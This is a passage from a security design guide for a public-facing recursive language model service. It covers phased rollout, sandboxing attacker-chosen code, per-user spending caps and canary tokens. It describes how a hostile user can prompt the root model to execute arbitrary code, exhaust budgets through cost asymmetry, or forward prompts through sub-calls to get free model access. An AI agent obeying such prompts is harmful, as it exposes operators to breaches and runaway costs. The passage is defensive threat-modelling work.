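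Result checks are worth having from the start, because a failed batch that looks like an answer would make a prototype unreliable as a test of whether the method works. Saved turns and sub-calls also provide pilot data for setting limits later.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends deploying agents in phases that gradually increase their access and autonomy. The prototype's exemptions should end when someone loads a confidential file, adds a tool that can take actions, or gives a second person access. These changes often happen informally, so the loader could reject any corpus that isn't on the prototype's approved list.

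### A service open to strangers

In a public service, the person asking the question may be the attacker. Designs that separate a trusted request from untrusted documents don't help when the request itself is hostile. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* lists unexpected code execution among the main risks for agents, with crafted prompts as one cause. An RLM executes code by design, so a stranger can simply ask the root model to run a particular program. The sandbox therefore has to withstand code chosen by an attacker, which requires a separate kernel, and users must not share a sandbox, a cache or a saved session.

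The corpus should contain only documents that every user may read. If users can upload their own, each user's files should go into a sandbox that only that user's runs can access, with limits on the number, size and page count of files. The parser's sandbox needs its own kernel.

Spending is the other major change. Invicti describes OWASP's new concern as cost asymmetry, in which an attacker triggers expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. In the deployment above, one typed sentence can start an $8 run, and 75 such runs exhaust the daily budget. With a cap of $16 per user, an attacker would need 38 accounts to exhaust it. If new accounts get only $1 a day until the user has paid or verified an identity, the attacker would need 600 new accounts.

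ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes an expert who recommends budgets per user and per session, timeouts, and limits on agent steps, tool calls and simultaneous operations. Limiting simultaneous runs is particularly useful because one user with 20 open windows can fill the queue long before reaching a spending cap. The broker should also restrict what sub-calls can be used for. Otherwise, users can get free access to a general-purpose model by asking the root model to forward their prompts.

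It is impractical for a person to approve every public question, so ordinary users should not be able to start a full read or raise a limit. The website should show answers as plain text and withhold any that fail a check.

A public service also needs alarms and someone on duty who can stop a run when one goes off. NIST, NSA and CISA suggest canaries, according to The Vanguard USA. A canary here could be a fake key or document outside the sandbox that no legitimate run can reach. If anyone uses the key, or the canary's text appears in a prompt at the broker, code has crossed a boundary. The person on duty should then block all new runs, because every other sandbox may have the same gap. Before the service resumes, the team should repeat the boundary tests on the running system.
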